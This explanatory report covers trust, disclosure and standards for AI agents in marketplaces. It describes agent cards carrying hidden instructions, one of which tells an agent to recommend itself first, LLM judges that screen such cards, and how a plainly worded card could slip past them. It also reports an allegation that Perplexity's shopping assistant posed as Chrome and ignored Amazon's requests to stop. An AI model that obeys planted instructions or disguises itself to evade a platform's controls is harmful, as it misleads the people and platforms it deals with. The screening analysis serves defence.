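3. A separate language model judges the meaning of the text. It has no tools or memory, so a hidden instruction that fools it can't spread to the orchestrator.

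The platform then decides what to do with the results. For example, it could let benign cards through and have a person review the others.

Two annotators independently labelled the 310 cards to test the judging step. They agreed on 300, and all 10 disagreements were between "benign" and "suspicious". Their final labels, after discussing those 10, were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent, included an instruction to make that agent the top recommendation. SECCARD's fixed rules rated it only suspicious because the instruction was phrased like ordinary advertising.

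The annotators judged the cards' text and did not observe the agents, so they could have labelled an agent that steals from customers "benign" or an honest one with a boastful description "suspicious". A plain, polite card that gave the wrong spending limit would probably also pass.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues gave nine judge models the same instructions and counted suspicious and malicious cards together as untrustworthy. The last column shows the judges' results on 260 artificial cards that contained attacks. On these, calling a malicious card "suspicious" counted as an error.

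| Judge | Untrustworthy real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) | Alarms that were right | Artificial attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 33% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 26% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% | 71% |
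| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 18% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 18% | 43% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 39% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the annotators' three labels. It caught 89.3% of the untrustworthy cards and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. The sample included only 28 untrustworthy cards, so the model's true detection rate could plausibly be between about 73% and 96%.

Phi-4 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign cards. Mistral Nemo did well on the real cards but missed about three-quarters of the artificial attacks, so good results on today's public cards don't guarantee protection against a determined attacker.

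Judged only on separating trustworthy from untrustworthy cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 7 mistakes and GPT-5.5 made 17. Flash Lite missed two more untrustworthy cards but raised 12 fewer false alarms. For a platform that needs only this distinction, GPT-5.5 is therefore the better choice on the real cards only if missing an untrustworthy card does more harm than six false alarms.

### How often an alarm would be right

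The share of alarms that are right depends on how common untrustworthy cards are. If p is their share, r is the share of them that the judge catches, and f is the share of benign cards that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The marketplace also needs to know how many untrustworthy agents get through. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, 271 of the 310 cards pass and 3 of those are untrustworthy, or about 1.1%. If each of those three agents would cost the marketplace €10,000 and the other agents nothing, the expected loss is about €111 per admission. The table gives the results for other values of p:

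| Untrustworthy cards among applicants | Alarms that are right | Untrustworthy cards among those that pass | Expected loss per admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 4.6% | €461 |
| 9% (28 in 310) | 64% | 1.1% | €111 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.11% | €11 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% | €1 |

If 10,000 agents apply and 1 in 100 cards is untrustworthy, the judge raises about 584 alarms, of which 89 are correct. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need 97 hours, and might start dismissing alarms without reading the cards.

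The expected losses are probably underestimates, because they are based on the assumption that untrustworthy wording is a sign of untrustworthy conduct. A fraudster who knows about the screening can write a plainly worded card. If 1 in 100 applicants were fraudsters of this kind and the judge caught none of them, the expected loss would be at least €100 per admission instead of €11.

### Refusing, limiting, testing or requiring backing

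The marketplace can reduce the chance of a loss, its size, or both. If 28 of 310 agents are untrustworthy and each can cost the marketplace €10,000, the expected loss per admission without screening is €903. Screening with GPT-5.5 reduces this to €111. Limiting each agent's total spending to €500, without screening, reduces it to about €45. Using both precautions reduces it to about €6.

When the marketplace can't check a claim, it should usually start by admitting the agent with narrow permissions. It might let the purchasing agent place up to €500 of orders, with no access to other customers' data. These limits protect the marketplace against both fraud and honest mistakes, so it doesn't have to tell them apart.

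Testing is a good way to check claims about ability. The marketplace could have the agent place orders from a dummy catalogue and plant a harmless hidden instruction in some entries. An agent that obeys such instructions 10% of the time has an 88% chance of being caught in 20 attempts. For an agent that obeys 3% of the time, the chance is only 46%, and the marketplace would need about 100 attempts to raise it to 95%. The result applies only to the tested version, and an agent may behave differently if something in the catalogue reveals that it is a test.

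For larger risks, the marketplace can require the furniture maker to put something at stake. In Grossman's example, buyers can't easily verify how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. The seller can therefore offer a warranty against breakdown instead of a claim about quality. Similarly, the furniture maker may be unable to prove that its agent resists hidden instructions, but it can promise to pay for any order the agent places by mistake.

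A guarantee like this also discourages companies with unreliable agents from joining, even if the marketplace can't tell which agents are unreliable. Suppose access to the marketplace is worth €300 a year to each company, and a failure costs €10,000. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the guarantee costs its company €100 on average, so joining is worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the guarantee costs €1,000 on average, and the company stays away.

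The guarantee is worth little if the company can't pay, so the marketplace might ask for a deposit. The two may also disagree about who is to blame for a failure. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but the purchasing agent might fail because of a hidden instruction in the marketplace's own catalogue. The furniture maker could reasonably refuse to pay for that.

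Some systems already require stronger backing for claims when more value is at risk. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the blockchain protocol ERC-8004 relies on reputation based on client feedback for low-stakes tasks. High-stakes tasks can require attestation, a cryptographic proof, or someone with money at stake to repeat the work.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For example, a fraudster could complete 200 flawless orders of €20 and then default on one of €10,000. The paper distinguishes reputation (an agent's public record) from trust (the threshold each party sets for a particular task). The marketplace could therefore give more weight to past orders similar in size to the new one.

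A policy for the marketplace might look like this:

| Request | What could go wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Search public catalogues | Heavy traffic | A limit on requests |
| Order up to €500 in total | A small loss | The buyer's access token and a cap at the checkout |
| Order up to €5,000 in total | A loss the company can repay | Also a dummy-catalogue test and a guarantee |
| Order up to €20,000 in total | A loss the company may not be able to repay | Also a deposit and an independent audit of the running version |
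| Read other customers' price lists | A leak that nobody can undo | Refusal |

### Declaring where evidence is missing

A blank field doesn't show whether a developer failed a test, never ran it or thought it irrelevant. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "trust profile declaration" that would make part of this explicit. For each way of using an agent, its developer would list which properties it has evidence for and how strong that evidence is.

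They focus on agents that write software, and they use five properties. Functional adequacy means the agent does the job, and contextual groundedness means its work fits the project. Verifiability means others can check the work, and stability means the agent behaves consistently. Failure impact covers how severe the agent's failures are and how easily people can notice and repair them.

The evidence a platform needs depends on how the agent's work will be used. If a programmer reads an agent's bug fix before accepting it, correctness matters most, because the programmer can catch an error. The consequences of failure matter more when the agent installs the fix without review, since a subtle error may go unnoticed until the software breaks. Pranav V and colleagues say that existing agent manifests have no field for this distinction.

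For the purchasing agent, a simplified declaration with three of the properties could look like this:

```
[
  {
    "use": "A person approves each order",
    "functional_adequacy": "strong: 300 past orders",
    "stability": "weak: 10 repeated tasks",
    "failure_impact": "no evidence"
  },
  {
    "use": "The agent orders on its own",
    "functional_adequacy": "weak: 12 past orders",
    "stability": "no evidence",
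    "failure_impact": "no evidence"
  }
]
```

With this declaration, the marketplace could allow larger orders when it receives Maria's approval for each one and set a low limit when the agent acts alone. Without it, the marketplace might see only "300 successful orders" and assume the agent had placed them by itself.

Pranav V and colleagues also suggest that agents attach a list of unresolved points to work they hand over. In their example, an agent passes on a software design and notes that it has not checked the version of one component. The next agent can check the version before building on the design.

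The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether such declarations improve decisions. Pranav V and colleagues leave open what counts as each level of evidence, so two developers may rate the same evidence differently. They also leave open how to combine declarations from several agents.

Developers also need a reason to fill in the form honestly. Suppose the marketplace sets an agent's limit at €100 if its developer leaves the field blank, €500 if the developer declares a gap, and €5,000 only if the developer claims to have evidence and backs up that claim. A developer who has a gap and can't fake the backing then does best by declaring the gap. If the marketplace refused every agent with a declared gap, the same developer would leave the field blank.

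### Do platform limits make declarations unnecessary?

Declarations may seem hardly worth collecting if a €500 limit protects the marketplace better than the best judge in the SECCARD study. *Trust Without Trusting* cites Hu and Rong's list of six kinds of trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Constraint, which means restricting what an agent can do, depends least on anyone's honesty.

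But a low limit also blocks profitable orders. If the marketplace earns a 2% commission, a €5,000 order brings in €100. At the rates in the SECCARD study, the expected loss from letting an unscreened agent risk €5,000 is about €452, so the marketplace would lose money on that order on average. For a screened agent, the expected loss is about €55, so the order is worth accepting. The marketplace needs information about agents to decide which ones can have a higher limit.

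Limits also depend on knowing who runs each agent. A company that registers 100 agents under different names, each with a €500 limit, can expose the marketplace to €50,000 in losses. To cap the company's total, the marketplace has to know that the same company runs all the agents, and it will need better evidence than the company's own word.

A checkout limit can't control what an agent does with a confidential price list after downloading it, so the marketplace has to either withhold the list or rely on a promise and a contract. The marketplace could leave order limits off its admission form because it can enforce them at checkout, but it would still need to ask who runs the agent, what other tools can read the data and how long the company keeps it.

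## What does disclosure give away?

The marketplace wants to know who runs the purchasing agent, which tools it uses and how secure it is. Those answers would also help attackers, competitors and companies that track people online, so the furniture maker has good reasons not to publish all of them.

### What an attacker could use

In *SD Agent*, an Internet-Draft from the network company Cisco, Nandakumar and Jennings (2026) warn that attackers can fetch Agent Cards to list everything an agent does and look for a way in. A posture report would help attackers more. The purchasing agent's report gives the version of its PDF reader, 2.0.1. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in that version, and 20 out of 1,000 purchasing agents use it. An attacker who can read the reports needs to send a malicious quotation only to those 20 agents. Without the reports, the attacker has to send it to all 1,000,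 and any of the companies running them might raise the alarm.

Other fields in the report would help a fraudster too. A clerk has to approve orders above €400, so the fraudster would keep each false order at €399. The furniture maker keeps its logs for 90 days, so a fraud that went unnoticed for three months would be hard to reconstruct. In the last test, 6 of 200 attacks succeeded, which suggests that an attacker would need about 33 attempts on average.

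Keeping the report secret mainly gives the furniture maker more time to install the update. It doesn't fix the PDF reader, and some attackers will try every agent without seeing its report.

### What a competitor could learn

The purchasing agent's card lists the materials it buys. If the furniture maker adds marine plywood, a rival may guess that it plans to make furniture for boats. A list of approved suppliers shows where its timber comes from, and a list of customers shows a rival whom to approach with a lower price. Search services that index public catalogues make this information easier to find, and they may keep copies after the furniture maker changes the original.

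The spending limit is also commercially sensitive. A supplier that knows the agent can spend €5,000 may ask €4,900 for timber it would have sold for €4,200.

### What services could learn about a person

After the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan wrote about what agents reveal about the people who use them. She compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instruction reveals the person's medical condition, budget and secret job search, as well as the interest in flying that the website visits would show. Flanagan points out that no company involved in the booking necessarily needs all of this information.

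Identifiers that let different services connect a person's activities are a particular concern. If an agent shows the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a recruitment site, those services can combine their records about the person it acts for.

Some of this information may soon reach more companies. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* describes a proposal from EMVCo, which develops technical standards for card payments. Under the proposal, companies involved in a payment could store and retrieve a record of what the consumer authorised an agent to do. The record would help them check whether a purchase was within the agent's authority, but it would also show them what the consumer wanted.

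Flanagan argues that a service can check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Suppose the purchasing agent orders screws from a web shop where Maria has no account. The shop needs evidence that someone entitled to spend the furniture maker's money has approved up to €500, but it doesn't need Maria's name. The furniture maker can keep the record that links the order to her and produce it in a dispute. The record would still help establish who is liable when something goes wrong, which Flanagan considers perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents.

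### A short public card and a fuller private one

The simplest precaution is to publish less. The furniture maker could put the agent's name, purpose and address in its public card and keep the rest in the longer card that A2A allows behind a login. Nandakumar and Jennings suggest these levels:

| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| The public | Name, description and names of skills |
| The company's own staff and systems | Also addresses, protocol features and the provider |
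| People diagnosing a fault | Also login methods and version details |
| Partner companies | Whatever the companies have agreed |

This needs no new cryptography, and for a company with a few regular partners it may be enough. But readers have to identify themselves to log in, so they give up some of their own privacy. The furniture maker also needs a separate signature for every version of the card. Nandakumar and Jennings list seven parts of a card that an agent might show or withhold, which makes 128 possible combinations.

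### Selective disclosure with SD-Card

With selective disclosure, an issuer signs the card once and the agent chooses which fields to show each reader. Nandakumar and Jennings' version, the SD-Card, uses SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens), which the IETF published as a standard in November 2025.

Suppose the furniture maker wants a supplier to see the agent's order limit but not its customer list, and an auditor to see both. A2A has no standard field for either, so the furniture maker adds them. The process then works as follows:

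1. The furniture maker sends the card's contents and the agent's public key to a registry, which acts as the issuer.
2. For each field that the agent may withhold, the registry generates a long random string, called a salt. It combines the salt with the field's name and value. The result is called a disclosure.
3. The registry hashes each disclosure, puts the hashes in the card in place of the fields, and signs the card.
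4. The registry gives the agent the signed card and both disclosures.
5. The agent sends the supplier the card and the disclosure for the order limit. It adds a short proof signed with its own private key, which names the supplier and gives the time.
6. The supplier checks the registry's signature, hashes the disclosure and looks for the result in the card. It then checks the agent's proof against the public key in the card.

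The disclosures could look like this, with the salts shortened:

```
["q8ZrT4...", "order_limit_eur", 5000]
["M2xwK9...", "customers", ["Hotel Aurora", "Lindner Offices"]]
```

The signed card contains only their hashes, which are also shortened here:

```
{
  "iss": "https://registry.example",
  "sub": "agent:purchasing-agent",
  "name": "Purchasing agent",
  "exp": 1798761600,
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
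  "_sd": ["kP3vH7...", "Zt81Qe..."],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "...": "..." } }
}
```

If the agent changed 5000 to 9000 in the disclosure, its hash would no longer match any in the card. The supplier gets a hash of the other disclosure but can't use it to work out who the customers are, or even that the field is called `customers`. The auditor receives the same card with both disclosures and checks each the same way.

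The salt prevents the supplier from guessing the limit. Without it, the supplier could use an ordinary computer to hash every whole-euro limit up to €1 million and compare the results with the card in a few seconds at most. The IETF recommends at least 128 random bits, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ possible salts.

The IETF also requires a new salt for each field, but the worked examples in Nandakumar and Jennings's draft use the same one throughout. If a developer copied this, the supplier would learn the salt from the disclosed order limit and could use it to test guesses about the customer list. If the list held two names from 1,000 likely customers, there would be only about a million possibilities to test. Under the draft's instructions, the issuer also hashes the encoded disclosure while the verifier hashes the decoded one, so a program that followed both would reject genuine fields. Nandakumar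 and Jennings had replaced this version with a renamed draft by September 2026.

A hidden field can also only be revealed in full or not at all. The supplier may need to know only that the agent can pay €1,000, but revealing the field shows its full €5,000 limit. To protect its bargaining position, the furniture maker could ask the registry to sign separate fields, such as "may order €1,000" and "may order €5,000", and show only the one the order requires.

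### What the hashes do not hide

Some fields of an SD-Card are always visible, including the agent's name, description, identifier, software version and public key. The version is what an attacker would look for. The issuer's name can also reveal sensitive information. In the IETF's example, a credential from a cancer research institute may reveal that its holder has cancer even if every other field is hidden. The number of hashes can too, so the IETF recommends adding decoys, which are hashes that don't correspond to any field.

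The card also has the same signature, hashes and key each time the agent presents it, so two services that compare their copies can tell they dealt with the same agent, even if it showed neither any hidden fields. This hardly matters to the furniture maker, whose agent openly uses its name, but it would matter to the person booking the flight.

The IETF's remedy is batch issuance. The issuer signs many cards with the same contents, each with new salts and a new agent key, and the agent uses a different card for each service. The issuer also has to round or randomise the dates, since an exact issue time could link the cards.

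Services could link an agent's cards by its identifier or its public key, although Nandakumar and Jennings include batch issuance and claim that the cards can't be linked. They require the identifier to stay the same on every card, and it is always visible. Their example also registers a single public key for three kinds of reader.

An agent could instead have a different identifier and key for each service and reuse them on every visit. The marketplace could then recognise a returning agent and count its orders, but couldn't use the card to match its records with an airline's. If the agent changed its identifier on every visit, a dishonest user could get a fresh €500 limit each time.

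Batch issuance also can't stop an issuer from recognising its own cards. If a service passes a card back to the registry, the registry can tell which agent presented it. Nandakumar and Jennings would have registries log every card with the agent's identity and the disclosed fields, while the IETF advises issuers not to keep the cards they sign. Zero-knowledge proofs could offer more privacy, because they let an agent prove that it holds a valid card without showing the signature. The IETF (2025) has an early, incomplete draft of JSON Web Proof, a format that supports them.

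None of these methods controls what a reader does with a field after seeing it. The supplier can pass the order limit and the card to a rival, who can then use the registry's signature to confirm that the figure is genuine. The agent's own signed proof only stops the supplier from posing as the agent to services that require one.

### Disclosure in stages

Two agents can also reveal information gradually, as they find out whether they want to work together. Somoza (2026), in *Agent Trust Negotiation*, proposes a way to do this in an individual Internet-Draft that was due to expire on 30 November 2026 unless he renewed it. If the purchasing agent approached a supplier's agent, they would exchange four messages:

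1. The purchasing agent says what it wants to do and why. It links to signed documents that show what it is willing to do, who authorised it and what software it runs.
2. The supplier's agent checks these, links to its own documents and offers terms. It takes the lower of the two agents' numerical limits and the entries that their lists have in common. It drops any action that either agent has listed as one it refuses to take.
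3. The purchasing agent accepts, or makes a counter-offer, which the protocol allows twice.
4. The supplier's agent signs a receipt with the agreed terms, and the purchasing agent countersigns it.

In what Somoza calls minimum-disclosure mode, the purchasing agent sends only the documents its request requires. The supplier's agent can ask for more, but the negotiation ends if the purchasing agent declines.

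The agent shares or withholds each document as a whole. If its document gives a cost limit of $5,000 and the supplier offers $500, they agree on $500, but the supplier has seen the $5,000 limit. The supplier's documents are even more exposed, because Somoza's default method has the supplier publish links to them at a fixed address before negotiation starts.

The receipt can reveal a business relationship because it names both agents and records their agreed terms, and the agents may publish it in a public log. Somoza recommends publishing receipts for high-value sessions, which are probably the ones a competitor would most like to see. He forbids personal data in receipts and recommends identifiers that don't reveal who someone is, but an agent that uses one identifier for years may still be easy to recognise.

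Salted hashes could help here too. *Selective Disclosure for Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) uses them in receipts that record a transfer of authority between agents, so that a regulator, a business partner and the public can each see a different part. *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) applies the same method to records of what agents did, and adds decoys.

### Fields that an agent must not leave out

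An agent that chooses what to show can leave out what counts against it. For example, a registry might sign a card with a hidden field recording a purchasing agent's unresolved security incident. The agent can show the marketplace its order limit and test result but leave out the incident. The signature and every field the marketplace sees are still valid. The marketplace can't tell whether the card has an incident field, because the field's name is hidden and some of the hashes may be decoys.

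The IETF's rules address part of this problem. Issuers may not hide anything critical for checking whether a card is valid, such as its expiry date, and verifiers must confirm that every field they need for that check is present. The marketplace can apply the same rule to security by publishing a list of compulsory fields and rejecting any card that lacks one.

For the purchasing agent, the rules could look like this:

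| Field | Supplier | Marketplace | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the agent | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Order limit | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Unresolved incidents | Withheld | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Result and date of the last security test | Withheld | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Versions of all tools | Withheld | Optional | Compulsory |
| Amount above which a clerk must approve | Withheld | Optional | Compulsory |
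| Customer list | Withheld | Withheld | Compulsory |

A compulsory field works only if the issuer always includes it. If the registry adds an incident field only when there is an incident, the marketplace will reject honest agents with nothing to report. The registry should therefore record "none" for an agent without incidents and "not tested" for an untested one.

A card signed in March can't list an incident from November, so the marketplace could also require a card signed within the past week. It could still check this if issue times were rounded to the nearest day to make cards harder to link.

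Sometimes another agent passes the card on. Without the purchasing agent's own proof, that agent could remove a disclosure unnoticed. The proof covers the exact set of disclosures, so if one is missing from a card with a valid proof, the marketplace can tell that the purchasing agent left it out.

Compulsory fields bring back the risks that selective disclosure was meant to reduce. A large marketplace could demand the customer list, and the furniture maker might have to hand it over to keep trading there. Nandakumar and Jennings advise verifiers to request only what they need to decide on access, but a registry can't enforce that advice on a marketplace. The marketplace could follow it by removing any required field whose answer would never change its decision. It would then stop asking for the customer list, because it would admit the agent on the same terms whoever the furniture maker's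 customers were.

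## Who is writing the standards, and must anyone disclose?

The marketplace can reject any card that lacks an incident field, but only on its own site. Other platforms will use the same field only if they agree on a document that defines it, and only a law can require agents to fill it in everywhere. By December 2026, many organisations were writing such documents, but almost none were binding.

### From a company's specification to a law

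Suppose an engineer at the marketplace designs a field called `order_limit_eur`. At first, the field is part of the marketplace's own specification. The marketplace can change it overnight, and the furniture maker uses it only because it wants to trade there.

The engineer could submit the design to the IETF as an individual Internet-Draft, like the posture proposals. Nobody has to approve it, and it expires after about six months unless its author renews it.

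If an IETF working group adopts the draft, the draft becomes a working-group document. The group then controls the text and may rename or drop the field. Adoption means the group considers the problem worth solving and the draft a reasonable place to start.

After wider review, the IETF may publish the text as a formal standard in its RFC series. An RFC never changes, although a later one can replace it. Some RFCs are informational and do not set standards, including RFC 9334, which describes an architecture for attestation. National and international standards bodies also publish formal standards. Companies can usually ignore a formal standard unless a contract or law requires them to follow it.

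A law can bind companies that have never dealt with the marketplace or joined a standards group. It can set out the duty itself or refer to a standard for the details.

Open-source foundations publish many of the documents about agents. Their specifications have wider backing than a single company's but don't have to go through a formal standards body.

### NIST's initiative and concept paper

NIST writes security guidance that many companies use, but it doesn't regulate them. It announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST staff look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines for the industry groups that draft new ones. They also study how agents can prove their identity, and they develop security evaluations that could help consumers compare products. The National Science Foundation funds work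 on the security of open-source agent protocols.

Earlier that month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper for a related project. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which metadata is essential to an agent's identity, whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations.

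The purchasing agent shows why it matters which metadata is fixed and which can change. The name of the company that runs it can stay the same for years, but Maria's €500 limit applies to a single task. If the limit were part of the agent's fixed identity, the furniture maker would need to issue a new identity for every purchase. The marketplace, in turn, would struggle to keep a record of the agent's past orders if the company's name could change with each task.

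Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and whether its permissions can adjust when it gets new tools. They do not ask what an agent should report about its software versions or its last security test. The standards they list for possible use include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, but not A2A. The project therefore deals more with permissions than with capabilities or security posture.

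The concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside companies, where the company can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, the ones the marketplace most needs information about. Booth and colleagues say later phases could cover public-facing agents.

NIST has since widened the project. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update, and on 27 October NIST published ten design principles for both business and consumer agents. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and has limited, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

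Consumer agents remain the harder case. In August, NIST wrote that businesses have little or no control over the identity of agents that consumers bring. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on credentials that link an agent to its user, but NIST described that work as in its early phases.

In mid-November, the project was still collecting comments, with no fixed deadline, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September. NIST plans to test the principles in demonstrations and then publish a voluntary practice guide with working examples.

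### The IETF's auditing proposal

Several IETF working groups already cover subjects related to agents. The AUDIT proposal for linked records of what agents do would create another group.

A group usually starts with a "Birds of a Feather" session, a meeting to discuss whether a problem is clear enough and whether enough people want to work on it. Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson requested one in May 2026, together with Henk Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle. In the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) expected about 100 people to attend and named a proposed chair for the future group.

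She listed six existing groups whose technology overlapped with the proposal, including those for OAuth, workload identity, attestation and Web Bot Auth. The new group would define a common format for records. It would also need extensions to HTTP, the protocol for web requests, and possibly to OAuth, to link records from different companies. The overlap is a reason to have one group connect these technologies, but it also means the group would depend on changes to other groups' work.

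On 6 July, the IETF declined the request for a meeting, according to the proposal's history page, also edited by Kühlewind. Kühlewind and Birkholz still published a draft of the architecture in September, and Flanagan lists an AUDIT session among the events at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. Such a session can lead to a working group, but it doesn't adopt drafts or make them standards.

The furniture maker could start keeping records in the proposed format now, but it might have to convert them once the field names are settled.

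### Foundations and China's national standard

A2A and MCP each started as a single company's specification, and both are now at the Agentic AI Foundation. Foundation ownership reduces the risk that one company will change a format to suit itself. It doesn't oblige anyone to use the format, and the companies that send engineers to the working groups still have the most influence over it. The furniture maker can propose an order-limit field, but it has to persuade the maintainers and then wait for marketplaces to support the field.

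KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is a specification for agent identity and delegation, not an operating system. The identity-verification company Vouched donated it in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops open specifications for digital identity. DIF's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced the KYA-OS name on 22 April. The old name, MCP-I, had tied the specification to a single protocol.

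KYA-OS uses verifiable credentials to show which agent is acting, for whom, and within what limits. An organisation can support it at three levels:

| Level | What the organisation supports |
|---|---|
| 1 | Existing kinds of identifier, such as OpenID Connect logins |
| 2 | Decentralised identifiers, delegation through credentials, and revocation |
| 3 | Management of agents' identities from creation to retirement, permanent audit records, and KYA-OS on both sides of an exchange |

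The levels describe an organisation's identity systems, so a Level 3 agent can still perform poorly or run outdated software. DIF calls KYA-OS a standard, but in April a task force of several organisations was still refining the text and building prototypes. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods for consumers, and the seller could check the agent, the buyer and the permission. DIF's announcement doesn't include results from regular use.

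China has a seven-part national standard on agent interconnection. The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows whether it is mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or a guidance document (GB/Z). A company outside China may still have to support a recommended standard if its Chinese partners use it.

The table shows where the main efforts stood in late 2026:

| Effort | Kind of document | Latest known status |
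|---|---|---|
| A2A | Foundation specification | Version 1.0 since March 2026 |
| MCP's tool annotations | Part of a foundation specification | In use since March 2025; five proposals for additions by March 2026 |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | Draft specification from a group of companies | Version 0.91, August 2026 |
| KYA-OS | Foundation specification in development | With a task force in April 2026 |
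| Miller's posture drafts | Individual Internet-Drafts | Due to expire on 29 October 2026 unless renewed |
| AUDIT architecture | Internet-Draft from two authors | Published in September 2026; session on the topic in November |
| Agent authentication and authorization | IETF working-group draft | Adopted by September 2026 |
| SD-JWT, for selective disclosure | Formal IETF standard | Published in November 2025 |
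| NIST's ten principles | Voluntary government guidance | Published in October 2026; practice guide still to come |
| China's agent interconnection standard | National standard | Seven parts |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Law | Duty to inform people in force since August 2026 |

Permissions have the most mature standards documents, because OAuth existed long before language-model agents. Capabilities at least have a stable format in A2A, while standards for security posture are the furthest behind.

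### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act is the Act's main rule on transparency. It covers four situations, and in each it requires a provider (the company that develops a system or has it developed) or a deployer (the organisation that uses it) to disclose something:

| Situation | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
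| An AI system generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect |
| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to it |
| A deployer publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial |

Each duty has exceptions. For example, a deployer doesn't have to label AI-written text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Any required disclosure must be clear and must reach people no later than their first interaction with the system or exposure to it.

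If the purchasing agent emails a sales clerk at a timber supplier, the agent's provider must have designed it so that the clerk learns it is an AI system, for example through a line at the top of the first email. This duty doesn't apply when the agent sends an order to the marketplace's order service, because the agent isn't interacting with a person. The marketplace might find a machine-readable mark on text the agent sends, but the mark would show only that AI had generated the text, not which agent sent it or what its spending limit is.

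Other parts of the Act require providers to disclose capabilities, but not to platforms. Providers of general-purpose models must explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build systems on them. Providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that describe the system's performance and limits. An ordinary purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even if it did, the instructions would go to the furniture maker as the deployer, and the furniture maker would have no duty to pass them to the marketplace.

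No law, in the EU or elsewhere, appears to generally require an agent to declare its capabilities, permissions or security posture to the platform it acts on. A platform may still have a right to some of this information under a contract or industry-specific rules, such as those for banking.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the United States, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over whether a shopping agent can use a store without the store's consent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders.

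Amazon says it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon accuses Perplexity of then switching the feature back on and disguising its Comet assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025, saying that the assistant created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to stop customers from using Comet because AI agents don't see Amazon's advertising.

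Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal judge found "strong evidence" that the assistant broke the CFAA and temporarily barred it from Amazon's site. Perplexity appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief in its support with Mozilla and three other organisations.

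On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without permission. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits. The judges concluded that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law.

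This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, and the judges noted its limits (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity*, 2026). It concerned a temporary ban, so it didn't settle the lawsuit. The judges sent the case back to the lower court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Because the ruling depended on who had accessed the site, it didn't establish that agents must identify themselves or that they may pose as Chrome.

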